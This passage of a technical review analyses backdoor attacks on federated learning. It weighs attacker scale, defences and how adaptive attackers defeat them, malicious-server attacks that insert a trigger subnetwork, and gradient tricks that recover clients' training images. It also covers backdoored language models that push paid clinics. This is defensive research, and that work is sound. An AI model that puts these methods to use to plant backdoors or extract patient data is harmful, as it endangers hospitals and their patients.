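| Clients controlled | One attacker in every round | How many of the 3,000 clients take turns |
| Malicious updates | Between 300 and 400 | The round in which the attack stops |
| Marked training images | Batches of 64 images | The share of marked images and the amount of local training |
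| Aggregation weight | A tenth of each round, or 30 to 40 rounds' worth in total, if the server takes a plain average | The server's learning rate and any weighting by amount of data |
| Trigger pixels | Up to 1,024 in each marked image | The total, which depends on the number of marked images |

If each update came from a single batch in which every image was marked, 300 rounds would use 19,200 marked images, counting repeats. More batches per update could make that number much higher, and a smaller share of marked images could make it much lower.

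The missing quantities probably matter. *BackFed* and the SAB experiments by Xu and colleagues both attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 5 × 5 patch for about 300 rounds, with an average of one attacker among ten participants. The success rate was 58.2 per cent in *BackFed* and 97.6 per cent in the SAB experiments, which used the patch only as a baseline. The regular schedule may explain some of the difference, and the SAB attacker's high learning rate may explain more.

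The comparison between SAB and DBA is even less fair. Xu and colleagues built their DBA trigger from four blocks of 1 × 2 pixels. The total of 8 pixels is a third of what Xie and colleagues used on the same images, and that earlier work had found that larger triggers succeed more often and last longer. Xu and colleagues also do not say how they distributed the pieces. With one attacker per round, the clients may have taken turns, in which case each piece appeared in only a quarter of the attack rounds. Both choices would put DBA at a disadvantage unrelated to the visibility of its trigger.

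Applying the 2026 findings to SAB is an inference, because Lian and colleagues tested small patches under FedAvg and list triggers that are not patches as an open problem. The benefit of adding attackers probably carries over, since more malicious updates should reinforce any trigger. Sun and colleagues found in 2019 that success against an undefended server depends largely on the fraction of attackers. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that another attack also became more successful and more persistent as the share of compromised clients rose from 10 to 15 and then 25 per cent.

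The findings on splitting are harder to apply to SAB, because its encoder spreads one string across the whole image, and a quarter of the resulting pixel changes might not be enough for the model to recognise the trigger. When Lian and colleagues moved the bars of the whole trigger from one corner to all four, its success rate after 100 honest rounds rose by only 2.3 points, so spreading the trigger out did little by itself. This result bears on Xu and colleagues' claim that a trigger covering the whole image is harder to erase, although four bars are still far from a trigger that changes every pixel.

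## Deployed systems: how many clients an attacker could hold and who runs the server

An experimenter can give an attacker a tenth of all clients by changing one setting, but a real attacker has to break into them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) starts its critique of research on poisoning federated learning from this difference. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its phone keyboard, Gboard. The paper notes that leading attacks assumed control of up to 25 per cent of clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to reach that share.

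### How many phones could an attacker hold?

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker realistic. One poisons the data on compromised devices before training starts and never sees the global model. The other breaks into devices, sees the model whenever the server selects one of them, and alters updates throughout training. (The paper's text and summary table label these two attackers T4 and T5 in opposite orders.) They expect an attacker to poison the data of at most 0.1 per cent of clients, or to alter the updates of at most 0.01 per cent, since breaking into a device is harder than changing its data.

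The table compares these limits with the attacks in earlier sections.

| Limit or experiment | Malicious share | Same share of a billion phones |
|---|---|---|
| SAB, one attacker in every round of ten | 10% | 100 million |
| Lian and colleagues, four attackers | 4% | 40 million |
| Limit for poisoned data | 0.1% | 1 million |
| Neurotoxin, larger simulation | 0.05% of updates | 500,000 |
| Limit for altered updates | 0.01% | 100,000 |
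| Model replacement on Reddit posts, 8 attackers | 0.0096% | 96,000 |

SAB exceeds the limit for altered updates by a factor of 1,000. Model replacement on Reddit posts falls just within the limit. The share of phones that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic may therefore be enough to plant a backdoor if the server only averages the updates.

The limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from a count of compromised devices. The main argument for these limits is cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and disable their protections. At that price, 250 million phones would cost $6.25 billion and 100,000 would cost $2.5 million. The attacker could instead rent access to a network of hacked phones or tamper with a popular app. The attacker would also have to evade antimalware software and keep its code working as the target app changed. Shejwalkar and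 colleagues argue that anyone with this much access could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud or ransomware.

The cost of phones is a much better argument against an attacker holding 250 million of them than against one holding 100,000, which a government or a large criminal group could probably afford. Smaller networks would also cost less to attack. Wainakh and colleagues note that many apps have smaller user bases, although in 2022 they knew of none that used federated learning. In an app with 100,000 users, 0.01 per cent is ten phones, or $250 worth of hardware. Fake clients would be cheaper still, but Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider keeps them out.

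They think an insider at the company behind the app could more plausibly control a double-digit percentage of clients. But such an insider could probably control the server as well, which most papers on malicious clients rule out. In a phone network, an attacker working at the scale of the SAB experiments would probably have the company's level of access rather than a client's.

### Which clients see the global model?

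Xu and colleagues assume that a SAB attacker knows the current global model because every client receives it. When the clients are phones, only those selected for the round receive it. A phone also holds a finished model for everyday use, but querying that model reveals nothing about the current parameters of the one in training. An attacker can read those parameters only by breaking into a phone that the server selects.

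If an attacker controlled 0.01 per cent of a very large number of phones, and each round selected 50 phones at random, the attacker would have at least one selected phone in about 0.5 per cent of rounds. With 5,000 phones per round, this rises to 39 per cent, so the attacker still would not receive the model in most rounds.

An attacker who can only edit a phone's photographs could plant SAB's marked images without seeing the model, but could not alter the update or raise the learning rate. Xu and colleagues' test of the hidden trigger alone apparently kept the higher learning rate, so it does not cover this attacker. In a group of hospitals that all take part in every round, each hospital sees every global model.

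### Lower accuracy is a different goal from a backdoor

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks that lower accuracy on all inputs. They chose these because they affect every user and a provider may not notice a loss of a few percentage points. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, poisoned data from 0.1 per cent of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent. Altered updates from 0.01 per cent of clients reduced it to 82.9 per cent. They concluded that federated learning over many devices is highly robust even with plain averaging.

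Some of the numbers are hard to interpret. The CIFAR-10 experiment had 1,000 clients, and 0.01 per cent of that is a tenth of a client, so the percentage presumably describes how often malicious updates appeared. For altered updates on handwritten characters, the introduction gives a drop from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent, but the results section gives a loss of about 2 points. A 10-point loss would support the conclusion much less well.

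The evidence for servers with simple defences is more consistent. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested three such defences, including a limit on the length of each update, and no attack reduced accuracy by more than 1 point within the limits they considered realistic. In an appendix, however, they accept that an attacker can insert a backdoor just by changing labels, even against state-of-the-art defences.

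An attacker trying to lower overall accuracy works directly against the honest clients, who are all training the model on the same task. Honest clients have few or no images with a backdoor's trigger, so their updates counteract the backdoor only incidentally.

In the *CARVY-FL* experiments, one to three malicious clients out of 100 were enough for a backdoor to reach an attack success rate of nearly 100 per cent on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The malicious clients combined a small patch with model replacement, all 100 clients took part in every round, and the single global model had no defence. One client in 100 is still 100 times the limit for altered updates on phones, but in a small group of organisations a single member makes up more than one per cent of the clients.

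### One hospital out of ten

For cross-silo training, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks that alter updates impractical, whatever percentage of clients the attacker controls. The members have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. A dishonest member would risk breaching its contract, and an outsider who broke in would risk prosecution. The attacker would also have to stay inside the organisation's systems for a long time. Shejwalkar and colleagues contrast this with large data breaches, which they say are brief and can steal information but not change the infrastructure.

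They tested poisoned data in this setting with 50 organisations, each collecting data from many individuals. A small percentage of the individuals supplied poisoned data, either spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few. Neither version affected overall accuracy, even with plain averaging. But if 1 per cent of individuals are malicious, they fill only half of one organisation even when concentrated as much as possible, so we can infer little from this test about a group in which one entire hospital is compromised.

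In a group of ten hospitals, one compromised member is 10 per cent of the clients. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (2025) describes a network of 21 Brazilian hospitals, where one member is just under 5 per cent. An attacker in such a network must hold at least one hospital, so its share always exceeds the limits for phones.

An attacker may not need to stay in a compromised system for long to plant a backdoor, since model replacement in the last round takes only one malicious update. Intruders can probably also change a victim's systems, since ransomware works by altering files.

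Contracts probably discourage a hospital's management from cheating. They do not stop an intruder or a dishonest employee, and they are harder to enforce if nobody notices the backdoor. Attacks by whole organisations seem unlikely, but there is no comparable evidence on how often someone could break into one.

### What an honest server can do

An honest server can limit the length of each update, filter out unusual updates, or retrain the global model on data it trusts.

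Norm bounding limits the length of each update, using the clipping formula from differential privacy without the noise. Suppose an attacker controls one of ten hospitals that have equal weight in a plain average, and the server limits updates to length 1. The attacker has trained a model that differs from the global model by length 2, so it sends an update of length 20 to replace the global model in one round. The server shortens this update to 1 and averaging divides it by ten, so it moves the global model by 0.1, which is 5 per cent of the way to the attacker's model.

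This prevents replacement in a single round, but an attacker who takes part in every round can repeat the attack. If the honest updates don't affect the attacker's progress, the attacker covers the full distance in 20 rounds. With 5,000 phones in each round, one attacker would need 10,000 rounds, so the same limit protects a large network much better than a small one.

The simplest kind of filtering treats each parameter separately. In a trimmed mean, the server drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If five hospitals send +0.3, −0.1, +0.4, +0.2 and +3.1 for one parameter, the plain average is 0.78. Dropping +3.1 and −0.1 gives 0.3, close to the four honest hospitals' average of 0.2.

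Other rules work on whole updates. Krum adds up the distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum repeats this selection to choose several updates, then averages them. The server has to compare every pair of updates, which is trivial for ten hospitals (45 pairs) but slow for 5,000 phones (about 12.5 million pairs). Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend norm bounding for phones partly because it takes no more computation than averaging.

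In retraining, or fine-tuning, the server trains the global model further on a small set of correctly labelled images after combining the updates. This can overwrite a weak backdoor.

### Combining the defences

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, argue that these defences fail in opposite ways. They measure an attack by its deviation, δ:

δ = ‖average honest update − average malicious update‖

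Filtering and norm bounding work best when δ is large, because filters can spot the malicious updates and norm bounding removes most of their length. Fine-tuning works best when δ is small, because the backdoor has changed the model only slightly. Suppose a filter stops every attack with δ above 5 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below 3. An attacker can defeat both with a δ of 4. The server closes this gap if it finds a filter and a fine-tuning method whose ranges overlap.

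The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients that defeated each defence, and the results with that number. Eight malicious clients, the most tested, did not defeat the defences in the last three rows. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, while Multi-Metrics filters them by three measures of distance.

| Server's defence | Malicious clients needed | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
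|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Norm bounding and fine-tuning | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Krum and fine-tuning | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME and fine-tuning | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

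The attacker in these tests knows the aggregation rule and its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. To get past Krum, for example, it mixes its update with the honest average and searches for the most malicious mixture that Krum still selects. An ordinary client, such as a hospital, can't see the other clients' updates and would have to guess them, so it would probably do worse.

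An attacker needs no special knowledge to defeat norm bounding. The attacker scales its update to exactly the permitted length, but sending a longer one and letting the server shorten it would have the same result. *BackFed* found that clipping stopped scaled updates completely, but its attackers all acted in a single round. Fenaux and colleagues report that one persistent attacker out of 20 defeats any length limit that still lets the model learn properly.

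The three successful combinations lowered main-task accuracy by between 5 and 10 points, from 84.6 per cent with eight attackers and no defence. Fenaux and colleagues seem to count a defence as broken only when the attack success rate reaches 50 per cent, so a defence can count as successful and still allow harm. With Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning, more than a third of marked images still ended up in the attacker's class, which would be unacceptable in a classifier for skin cancer.

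Fine-tuning also needs data the server can trust. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 images, 4 per cent of the total and slightly fewer than the 2,400 that each client held. They suggest using public images, volunteers' data or a trusted client. In the hospital example, the company has no photographs of its own, so one hospital might have to do the fine-tuning. If that hospital were the attacker, it could reinsert the backdoor.

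### Defences from 2026

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) aims to work without trusted data and without losing honest updates. The server first finds the layers where clients' updates differ most in direction. It groups clients by those layers, provisionally treats the largest group as honest, and then corrects the grouping using each client's record from earlier rounds. It keeps a suspicious update but replaces the suspect layers with those of a similar trusted client and gives the result less weight.

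With four malicious clients out of 20 on CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack success rate from 81.9 to 1.8 per cent, averaged over a simple patch attack, DBA and Neurotoxin. Main-task accuracy fell from 90.1 to 87.7 per cent. In each round, the server wrongly flagged about one of the 16 honest clients (5 to 9 per cent), compared with five for FLAME. False flags matter in a small group, where a hospital with unusual patients may be the only source of certain cases.

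In the same tests, FLAME also held the attack success rate to 1.8 per cent, although two clients defeated it in *Hammer and Anvil*. Success against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop attackers who adapt. Abacha and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers who knew the whole defence and disguised their updates as honest ones, and the success rate stayed below 2.6 per cent. Those attackers could not see other clients' updates, which is a fair assumption for a hospital but not for an attacker who has also compromised the server.

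*FedSurrogate* depends on a clear honest majority. The attack's success rate stayed below 2 per cent with up to 35 per cent malicious clients, but rose to 15.3 per cent when 40 per cent of clients were malicious and 74.9 per cent when 45 per cent were. That would suggest that a group of ten hospitals could cope with three malicious members but not with five. However, the smallest group tested had 20 clients, and the trigger was a red square, not a hidden pattern like SAB's.

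*CARVY-FL* trains separate models for separate groups of clients, and the models vote on each image. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so it can move at most one vote from the correct class to another. If 20 models vote 16 to 4 for the correct class, five malicious clients can reduce this to 11 to 9 but cannot change the outcome. On handwritten digits, with 50 images per client, this guaranteed more than 80 per cent accuracy against any five malicious clients out of 100. Ten hospitals could form five pairs, but each model would then learn from only two hospitals, which loses much of the benefit of working together.

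All these defences assume that the server applies them honestly. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in practice, citing systems from Google, Apple, IBM and the Chinese bank WeBank.

### Who runs the server?

With phones, the service provider that supplies the app usually also runs the server. Organisations have more choice and do not always hire an outside company to run it.

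*Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* (Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with three members: the drug company Roche and two academic medical centres, one in Switzerland and one in Germany. They trained a model to outline lesions in brain scans. The server ran in the cloud on Roche's platform, and tools from the firm Apheris controlled what could run at each site. Roche also supplied scans from an earlier trial, so it was both server operator and client.

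The server used FedAvg, and all three sites took part in each of the 50 rounds. If the server weighted the sites by the number of scans each used for training and validation, their influence was very uneven. The last column gives the factor by which each site would have to multiply its update to replace the global model.

| Site | Scans | Weight in the average | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
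| Roche | 105 | 28% | 3.6 |
| Swiss centre | 247 | 65% | 1.5 |
| German centre | 28 | 7% | 13.6 |

The Swiss centre alone would have had almost two thirds of the weight. If it were compromised, the two honest members would still be a majority by number, but they would have only just over a third of the weight.

Each site could decide which models and code ran on its data, and used software that listed approved datasets and procedures. The project also reviewed code centrally and distributed approved software from a central registry, so sites didn't have to review code by hand. Secret tokens kept outsiders from posing as members, and encryption protected updates on their way to the server. Hindawi and colleagues say the tokens limit poisoning attacks, but this applies only to attacks by outsiders, because a compromised member already has a token.

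The sites could also test the finished model on scans they had kept back, but this would reveal a backdoor only if some of those scans contained the trigger. A moderate loss of quality might not have raised suspicion either. On Roche's test scans, the shared model scored 0.80 on the Dice measure of overlap with experts' outlines, while a model trained only on Roche's data scored 0.88. The researchers attributed differences in performance to variation between the sites' data.

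None of the controls that Hindawi and colleagues list would let a site check the averaging. A site can subtract its own contribution from the change in the global model, but it cannot tell whether the rest came from the other sites or from the server. The system kept only the final round's parameters, so earlier rounds would be difficult to reconstruct. The server received the sites' original parameters, without added noise.

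The second project, described in *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer for cardiac CT* (2025), involved departments at eight German university hospitals, so one hospital is 12.5 per cent of the clients. They trained for 20 rounds with a variant of FedAvg. Heidelberg University hosted the server behind a firewall, and hospitals could connect only from inside their own networks, using encryption, passwords and approved internet addresses. These measures control who can reach the server, but they don't let the hospitals verify what it does with their updates.

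Wainakh and colleagues classify 13 of the 48 papers they reviewed as dealing with backdoors, and only one of those considers an attacker at the server. They attribute this lack of attention partly to the common assumption that the server is trustworthy, but point out that service providers have suffered many successful attacks.

Guidance for medical projects leaves much of this to agreements between the members. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (2026) recommends a written agreement that covers changes to the federated learning code and the obligations that remain when a member withdraws. The review *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (2026) adds that members should agree on who approves model updates and who responds to security problems, and should keep training logs. But if the company keeps the only log, it can record the correct average and send out a different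 model. To check the average, the hospitals would need either to see each other's updates, which could reveal patient data, or to rely on a technical guarantee such as attested hardware.

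## A malicious server: the DABS attack and reading clients' data

In *DABS*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a server that edits the global model directly. They described their work as the first on a malicious server that backdoors federated learning. The server trains a very small network on public images, overwrites part of the global model with it and sends the result to the clients. It needs none of the clients' data and has no update to scale.

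Servers edited global models before DABS. *WAFFLE* (2020) had a server retrain the global model after each aggregation to embed a watermark, which lets the owner prove that a copied model is theirs. The retraining reduced test accuracy by 0.17 per cent and required no training data. Several watermarking methods embed the watermark as a backdoor by training the model on mislabelled examples that only the owner knows. If the hospitals caught a company altering the global model, the company might therefore have an innocent explanation.

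### A small network inside the global model

*DABS* takes its method from *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021). Qi, Xie and colleagues considered a different attacker, who uses a computer virus to overwrite part of a model on someone's device. This attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameter values.

Each layer of a convolutional network has many parallel channels. The attacker prepares a subnetwork, which has only one channel in each layer, and installs it in three steps.

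1. The attacker trains the subnetwork to output a single number, close to 0 for an ordinary image and close to a large value a, such as 20, for an image with the trigger.
2. The attacker overwrites one channel in each layer of the full model with the subnetwork. It sets the connections between these channels and their neighbours to zero, so that neither part disturbs the other.
3. The attacker adds the subnetwork's output to the model's score for the chosen class and to no other score.

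The training in step 1 minimises the average, over a set of images x, of

[s(x) − 0]² + λ[s(T(x)) − a]²

where s is the subnetwork's output, T(x) is the image with the trigger added, and λ sets how much the second error counts. The images need no labels, because the subnetwork only has to recognise the trigger.

Suppose the hospitals' classifier gives a photograph a score of 6 for malignant and 2 for benign, or a 98 per cent probability of malignancy. If the photograph has no trigger, the subnetwork adds about 0 to the benign score, and the classification stays malignant. If the photograph has the trigger, the subnetwork adds 20, which raises the benign score to 22 and lowers the probability of malignancy to about one in nine million.

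The model loses whatever the overwritten channels contributed. These channels make up less than 0.05 per cent of the capacity of VGG-16, a wide convolutional network. Qi and colleagues tested four architectures on CIFAR-10, and the median attack success rate was above 99 per cent on all four. The median loss of main-task accuracy was 0.24 percentage points for VGG-16 and 0.64 for Wide-ResNet-40, but 3.45 for the narrower ResNet-110 and 9.37 for the compact MobileNet-V2. The *DABS* experiments use only VGG-16, which lost the least accuracy of the four.

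### The DABS experiments

Sun, Li and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each, and the server selected ten clients at random for each round. In the even version, each client had a random sample of the images. In the uneven version, each had two blocks of 250 images, each from a single class. The server trained its subnetwork on Tiny-ImageNet, a different collection of photographs. After the global model converged, at about round 50 with even data and round 100 with uneven data, the server inserted the subnetwork every ten rounds.

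The two comparison attacks put one malicious client into every round. In one, the client poisoned its data, and in the other, it wrote the subnetwork into its local model. In a fourth attack, the server inserted the subnetwork only once, at the end of training. The table gives the final results, with accuracy losses in percentage points.

| Trigger | Attack | Success, even data | Accuracy loss, even data | Success, uneven data | Accuracy loss, uneven data |
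|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | Client poisons data | 100% | 1.75 | 0.02% | 5.98 |
| White patch | Client inserts subnetwork | 99.92% | 0.93 | 84.08% | 3.28 |
| White patch | Server inserts it once | 96.84% | 3.29 | 100% | 0.28 |
| White patch | Server inserts it every ten rounds | 100% | 0.42 | 100% | 0.17 |
| Logo | Client poisons data | 12.34% | 1.47 | 13.27% | 5.94 |
| Logo | Client inserts subnetwork | 8.89% | 1.24 | 12.55% | 3.64 |
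| Logo | Server inserts it once | 99.60% | 7.85 | 99.81% | 0.54 |
| Logo | Server inserts it every ten rounds | 99.76% | 0.26 | 99.86% | 0.23 |

The server succeeded almost every time with either trigger, and repeated insertion hardly affected accuracy. The clients failed with the logo, with success rates close to the 10 per cent that a perfect classifier would score if the test included images already in the attacker's chosen class. But with the white patch, a client matched the server on evenly distributed data, so the server's advantage in these experiments depends heavily on the trigger.

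Sun, Li and colleagues attribute the clients' failure with the logo to differences between clients' data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because data poisoning also failed when data was distributed evenly across clients. The final figures also reflect only one point in training, and the researchers report that the attacks' success fluctuated severely from round to round.

The comparison probably understates what a client can do. Sun, Li and colleagues do not mention scaling, so averaging would move the global model only a tenth of the way to the malicious client's parameters in each round. If the honest clients did not change those parameters, the global model would need 22 rounds to get 90 per cent of the way there. A client using model replacement would try to cover the distance in one round. They also report that adding malicious clients did not raise the success rate, whereas Lian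 and colleagues found that it did in every setting they measured.

*DABS* reports that inserting the subnetwork once causes an "unacceptable" drop in accuracy. The results support this for even data, where the losses were 3.29 and 7.85 points, but not for uneven data, where they were 0.28 and 0.54. Hospitals are likely to have uneven data, and they would struggle to notice a loss of half a point. Even the larger losses may be partly due to an unlucky choice of channels, since some channels matter more to the model than others and the team chose them arbitrarily. Qi and colleagues also chose channels arbitrarily and inserted their subnetwork once into VGG-16 models trained on CIFAR-10, and their median loss was only 0.24 points.

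Repeated insertion probably does better because honest clients keep training the model between insertions, which repairs the damage to the main task. This training should hardly change the backdoor, because the subnetwork outputs almost nothing on ordinary images and so contributes almost nothing to the model's errors on them. The attacker creates parameters that honest clients leave almost unchanged, rather than having to find them as Neurotoxin's attacker does.

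There is less evidence that the attack works whatever the clients' data look like. Sun, Li and colleagues do not require the public images to resemble the private ones, but both of their collections consist of small colour photographs of everyday things. A subnetwork trained on such photographs might mistake a hair or a ruler mark in a skin photograph for its trigger. A company could reduce that risk by training the subnetwork on public photographs of skin.

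### Poisoned public data and edited language models

A server can also plant a backdoor through training material it gives clients. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) studies clients whose models have different architectures, so the server cannot average their parameters. Instead, the clients run their models on a shared public dataset and send back the predictions. The server averages the predictions, and each client trains its model to agree with the average.

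In one attack, the server generates the public dataset with a compromised language model and an image generator. The language model adds a trigger and a wrong label to a fifth of the examples outside the chosen class. Each client trains on this dataset, then on its own clean data. Because every model has learned the backdoor, the averaged predictions keep reinforcing it. The server's operator may not know about the attack, because the attacker only has to compromise the language model that the operator downloads.

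On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, the server's attack had a success rate of 83.76 per cent with 50 clients and 87.43 per cent with five. A client-side attack reached only 7.42 and 8.13 per cent, about the same as a clean model. The server's attack lowered main-task accuracy, which started below 50 per cent, by about 5 points.

The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image, and every client who received the poisoned images could look at them. A company that sends out "public" photographs therefore has a reason to hide the trigger during training, unlike a dishonest hospital, and SAB's encoder would be useful for hiding it.

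In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues apply the attack to language models that answer medical, legal and mental-health questions. When a user asks for a clinic, the backdoored model recommends one that paid to be advertised. The server trains the backdoor into the final model just before releasing it.

Their results show that a server sometimes needs client data. They fine-tuned a medical model on 200 examples from three different sources, with the trigger in a tenth of the examples. A language model graded the quality of the answers to ordinary questions out of ten.

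| Source of the 200 examples | Attack success rate | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 7.69 |
| Invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

The difference from *DABS* may come from how the server edits the model. *DABS* inserts a subnetwork, which leaves most parameters untouched, while fine-tuning can change all of them and shift the whole model towards the new examples. Zhu and colleagues therefore have the server reconstruct some of the clients' text from their updates and add the trigger to the reconstructed text. They report success rates of nearly 100 per cent, with little loss of quality, after reconstructing 5 to 20 per cent of the updates.

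### Recovering an image from one neuron

Without secure aggregation, the server sees each client's update separately. An update can contain an exact copy of a training image.

Take a photograph x with three pixels and a neuron in the model's first layer. The neuron has a weight for each pixel and a bias b, and it calculates w·x + b. If the result is positive the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it outputs zero. Let δ be the rate at which the model's error changes with the neuron's output. When the neuron is active, the gradients are

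∂L/∂b = δ and ∂L/∂w = δx

so dividing the second by the first gives x. If photograph A has pixel values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and δ is 0.4, the bias gradient is 0.4 and the weight gradients are 0.08, 0.20 and 0.36. Dividing each of these by 0.4 returns the three pixels. If the client sends an update from one training step instead of the gradient, the learning rate multiplies every value equally and cancels out.

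Clients normally train on batches, which blends the images together. Suppose a batch also contains photograph B, with pixels 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 and a δ of 0.1. If both photographs activate the neuron, the division gives a blend of four parts A to one part B.

A server that chooses the parameters can undo the blur. It sets all three weights to 1, so the neuron adds up the pixels. The total is 1.6 for A and 1.2 for B. A neuron with a bias of −1.0 responds to both photographs, but one with a bias of −1.4 responds only to A. If the two neurons affect the model's output equally, subtracting the second neuron's gradient from the first's leaves only B's contribution.

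| Neuron | Active for | Bias gradient | Weight gradients | Weight gradients divided by bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias −1.0 | A and B | 0.25 | 0.08, 0.105, 0.195 | 0.32, 0.42, 0.78 (a blend) |
| Bias −1.4 | A | 0.20 | 0.04, 0.10, 0.18 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 (A) |
| Difference | B | 0.05 | 0.04, 0.005, 0.015 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 (B) |

The server does not know the totals in advance, but a layer with 1,000 neurons lets it try many settings at once. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) made half of each neuron's weights negative and the other half positive but slightly smaller in magnitude. Most images then do not activate a given neuron, and sometimes exactly one image in a batch does. With 1,000 neurons and batches of 100 ImageNet photographs, the server recovered 45.7 per cent of the images exactly. Even with ordinary random weights, it recovered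 21.8 per cent.

Boenisch and colleagues name a company that coordinates the training, or a rogue employee there, as the likely attacker. The server can send the altered model to one chosen client and the real one to the others, so their training continues normally.

### Knowing when a reconstruction is correct

An attacker can usually see when a recovered image is a blend of two photographs, but a blend of two rows in a table of patients' ages and blood pressures may look like a third patient. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that solves this problem by proving which of its reconstructions are real.

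Their server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, as in the example. The difference between two neighbouring neurons then depends only on the records whose totals lie between the two biases. If no records lie in that interval, the difference is zero and the server stops searching it. In later rounds, the server divides the remaining intervals more finely.

Between rounds, the server also draws new random weights for the model's last layer. The difference for an interval with one record x is always a multiple of x. For an interval with two records, it is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and the ratio of β₁ to β₂ changes with the new weights. After dividing an interval, the server checks whether the old difference is a linear combination of the new ones. If it is, and the records in the original interval are linearly independent, then with probability 1 each non-empty new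 interval contains exactly one record.

The attack rests on five assumptions:

- The server can choose the parameters in every round but cannot change the model's architecture.
- The client uses the parameters it receives without checking them.
- The server knows the range of possible input values but has no other data.
- The client computes one gradient over its entire dataset in each round.
- The model consists of fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every input.

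In the main experiment, the client held 2,048 census records. The server recovered all of them in 11 rounds and in the 12th had proof that they were correct. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even when the researchers gave it the distance between the closest records. On CIFAR-10 images, the new attack recovered the client's whole dataset in 12 rounds.

The attack worked less well when clients took several training steps before replying, as they do in FedAvg. After 30 rounds, the server had recovered between 25 and 84 per cent of 1,024 records, depending on the batch size and the number of passes over the data. It also accepted some false records, so the proof no longer holds. In the best case, it had 863 real records and 116 false ones. The learning rate in these tests was only 0.0001, which keeps the model from changing much during local training and probably helped the attacker.

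### Could the company read the hospitals' photographs?

A company that works with the same hospitals throughout a project can complete twelve rounds with them. The cardiac CT project at eight German hospitals ran for 20 rounds and the multiple sclerosis project for 50. A phone that the server selects only once would be much harder to attack this way.

The architecture is a bigger obstacle, because the SAB experiments use a ResNet, whose convolutional layers mix neighbouring pixels before any fully connected layer receives them. Boenisch and colleagues get round this by setting the convolutional filters to pass the image through unchanged. Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Hear No Evil* that a client can easily detect such filters, because one value in each is far larger than all the others together.

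Wang and Li reviewed the known attacks of this kind and concluded that none is both highly effective and hard to detect under realistic conditions. The stealthiest, SEER, trains the altered model instead of setting its parameters by hand, and can extract an image from a batch of 512. But it depends on batch normalisation, a component that many newer networks lack, and on clients taking a single training step. Wang and Li propose that clients run a statistical check on the parameters before training.

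By that standard, Diana and colleagues' attack looks easy to catch. All neurons in the first layer have identical weights, which Boenisch and colleagues had already called inherently detectable in an earlier attack. The altered model would also classify badly, so a hospital could notice by testing it on a few of its own photographs. Diana and colleagues assume that clients do not check the model.

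Whether hospitals can rely on such checks depends on who writes the software. Wang and Li argue that a server cannot slip an extra layer into the model because standard software rejects or ignores parameters for unexpected layers. If the company also supplies the training program, it decides which layers the program accepts. The hospitals would then need to review the code, as the members of the multiple sclerosis project did.

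A company that only observes has a much harder task. It can guess an image, calculate the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the real one. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found this method unlikely to work on modern, performance-optimised image models, even when a client trains on one image at a time. Their conclusion doesn't cover servers that alter the model or attackers who have learned what clients' images typically look like.

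Even the possibility of a data leak has affected a hospital project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy authority concluded that the weights could expose patient information, and the providers did not extend the project.

### What the company would keep from SAB

The following table is an inference from the server attacks above, not a result of the SAB experiments. It assumes that the company can edit the global model and that the hospitals do not verify the averaging.

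| Part of SAB | What it does for a client | Would the company need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Hides the trigger | Only if someone may look at the marked images |
| Marked training images | Teach the model to react to the trigger | Yes, though public images may be enough |
| Dropping the largest 5 per cent of gradient values | Is meant to slow the loss of the backdoor | No, because it can insert the backdoor again |
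| Zeroing a fifth of the update | Is meant to raise the success rate | Probably not |
| High learning rate and an attacker in every round | Outweigh the honest clients | No |
| Marking photographs when the model is in use | Activates the backdoor | Yes |

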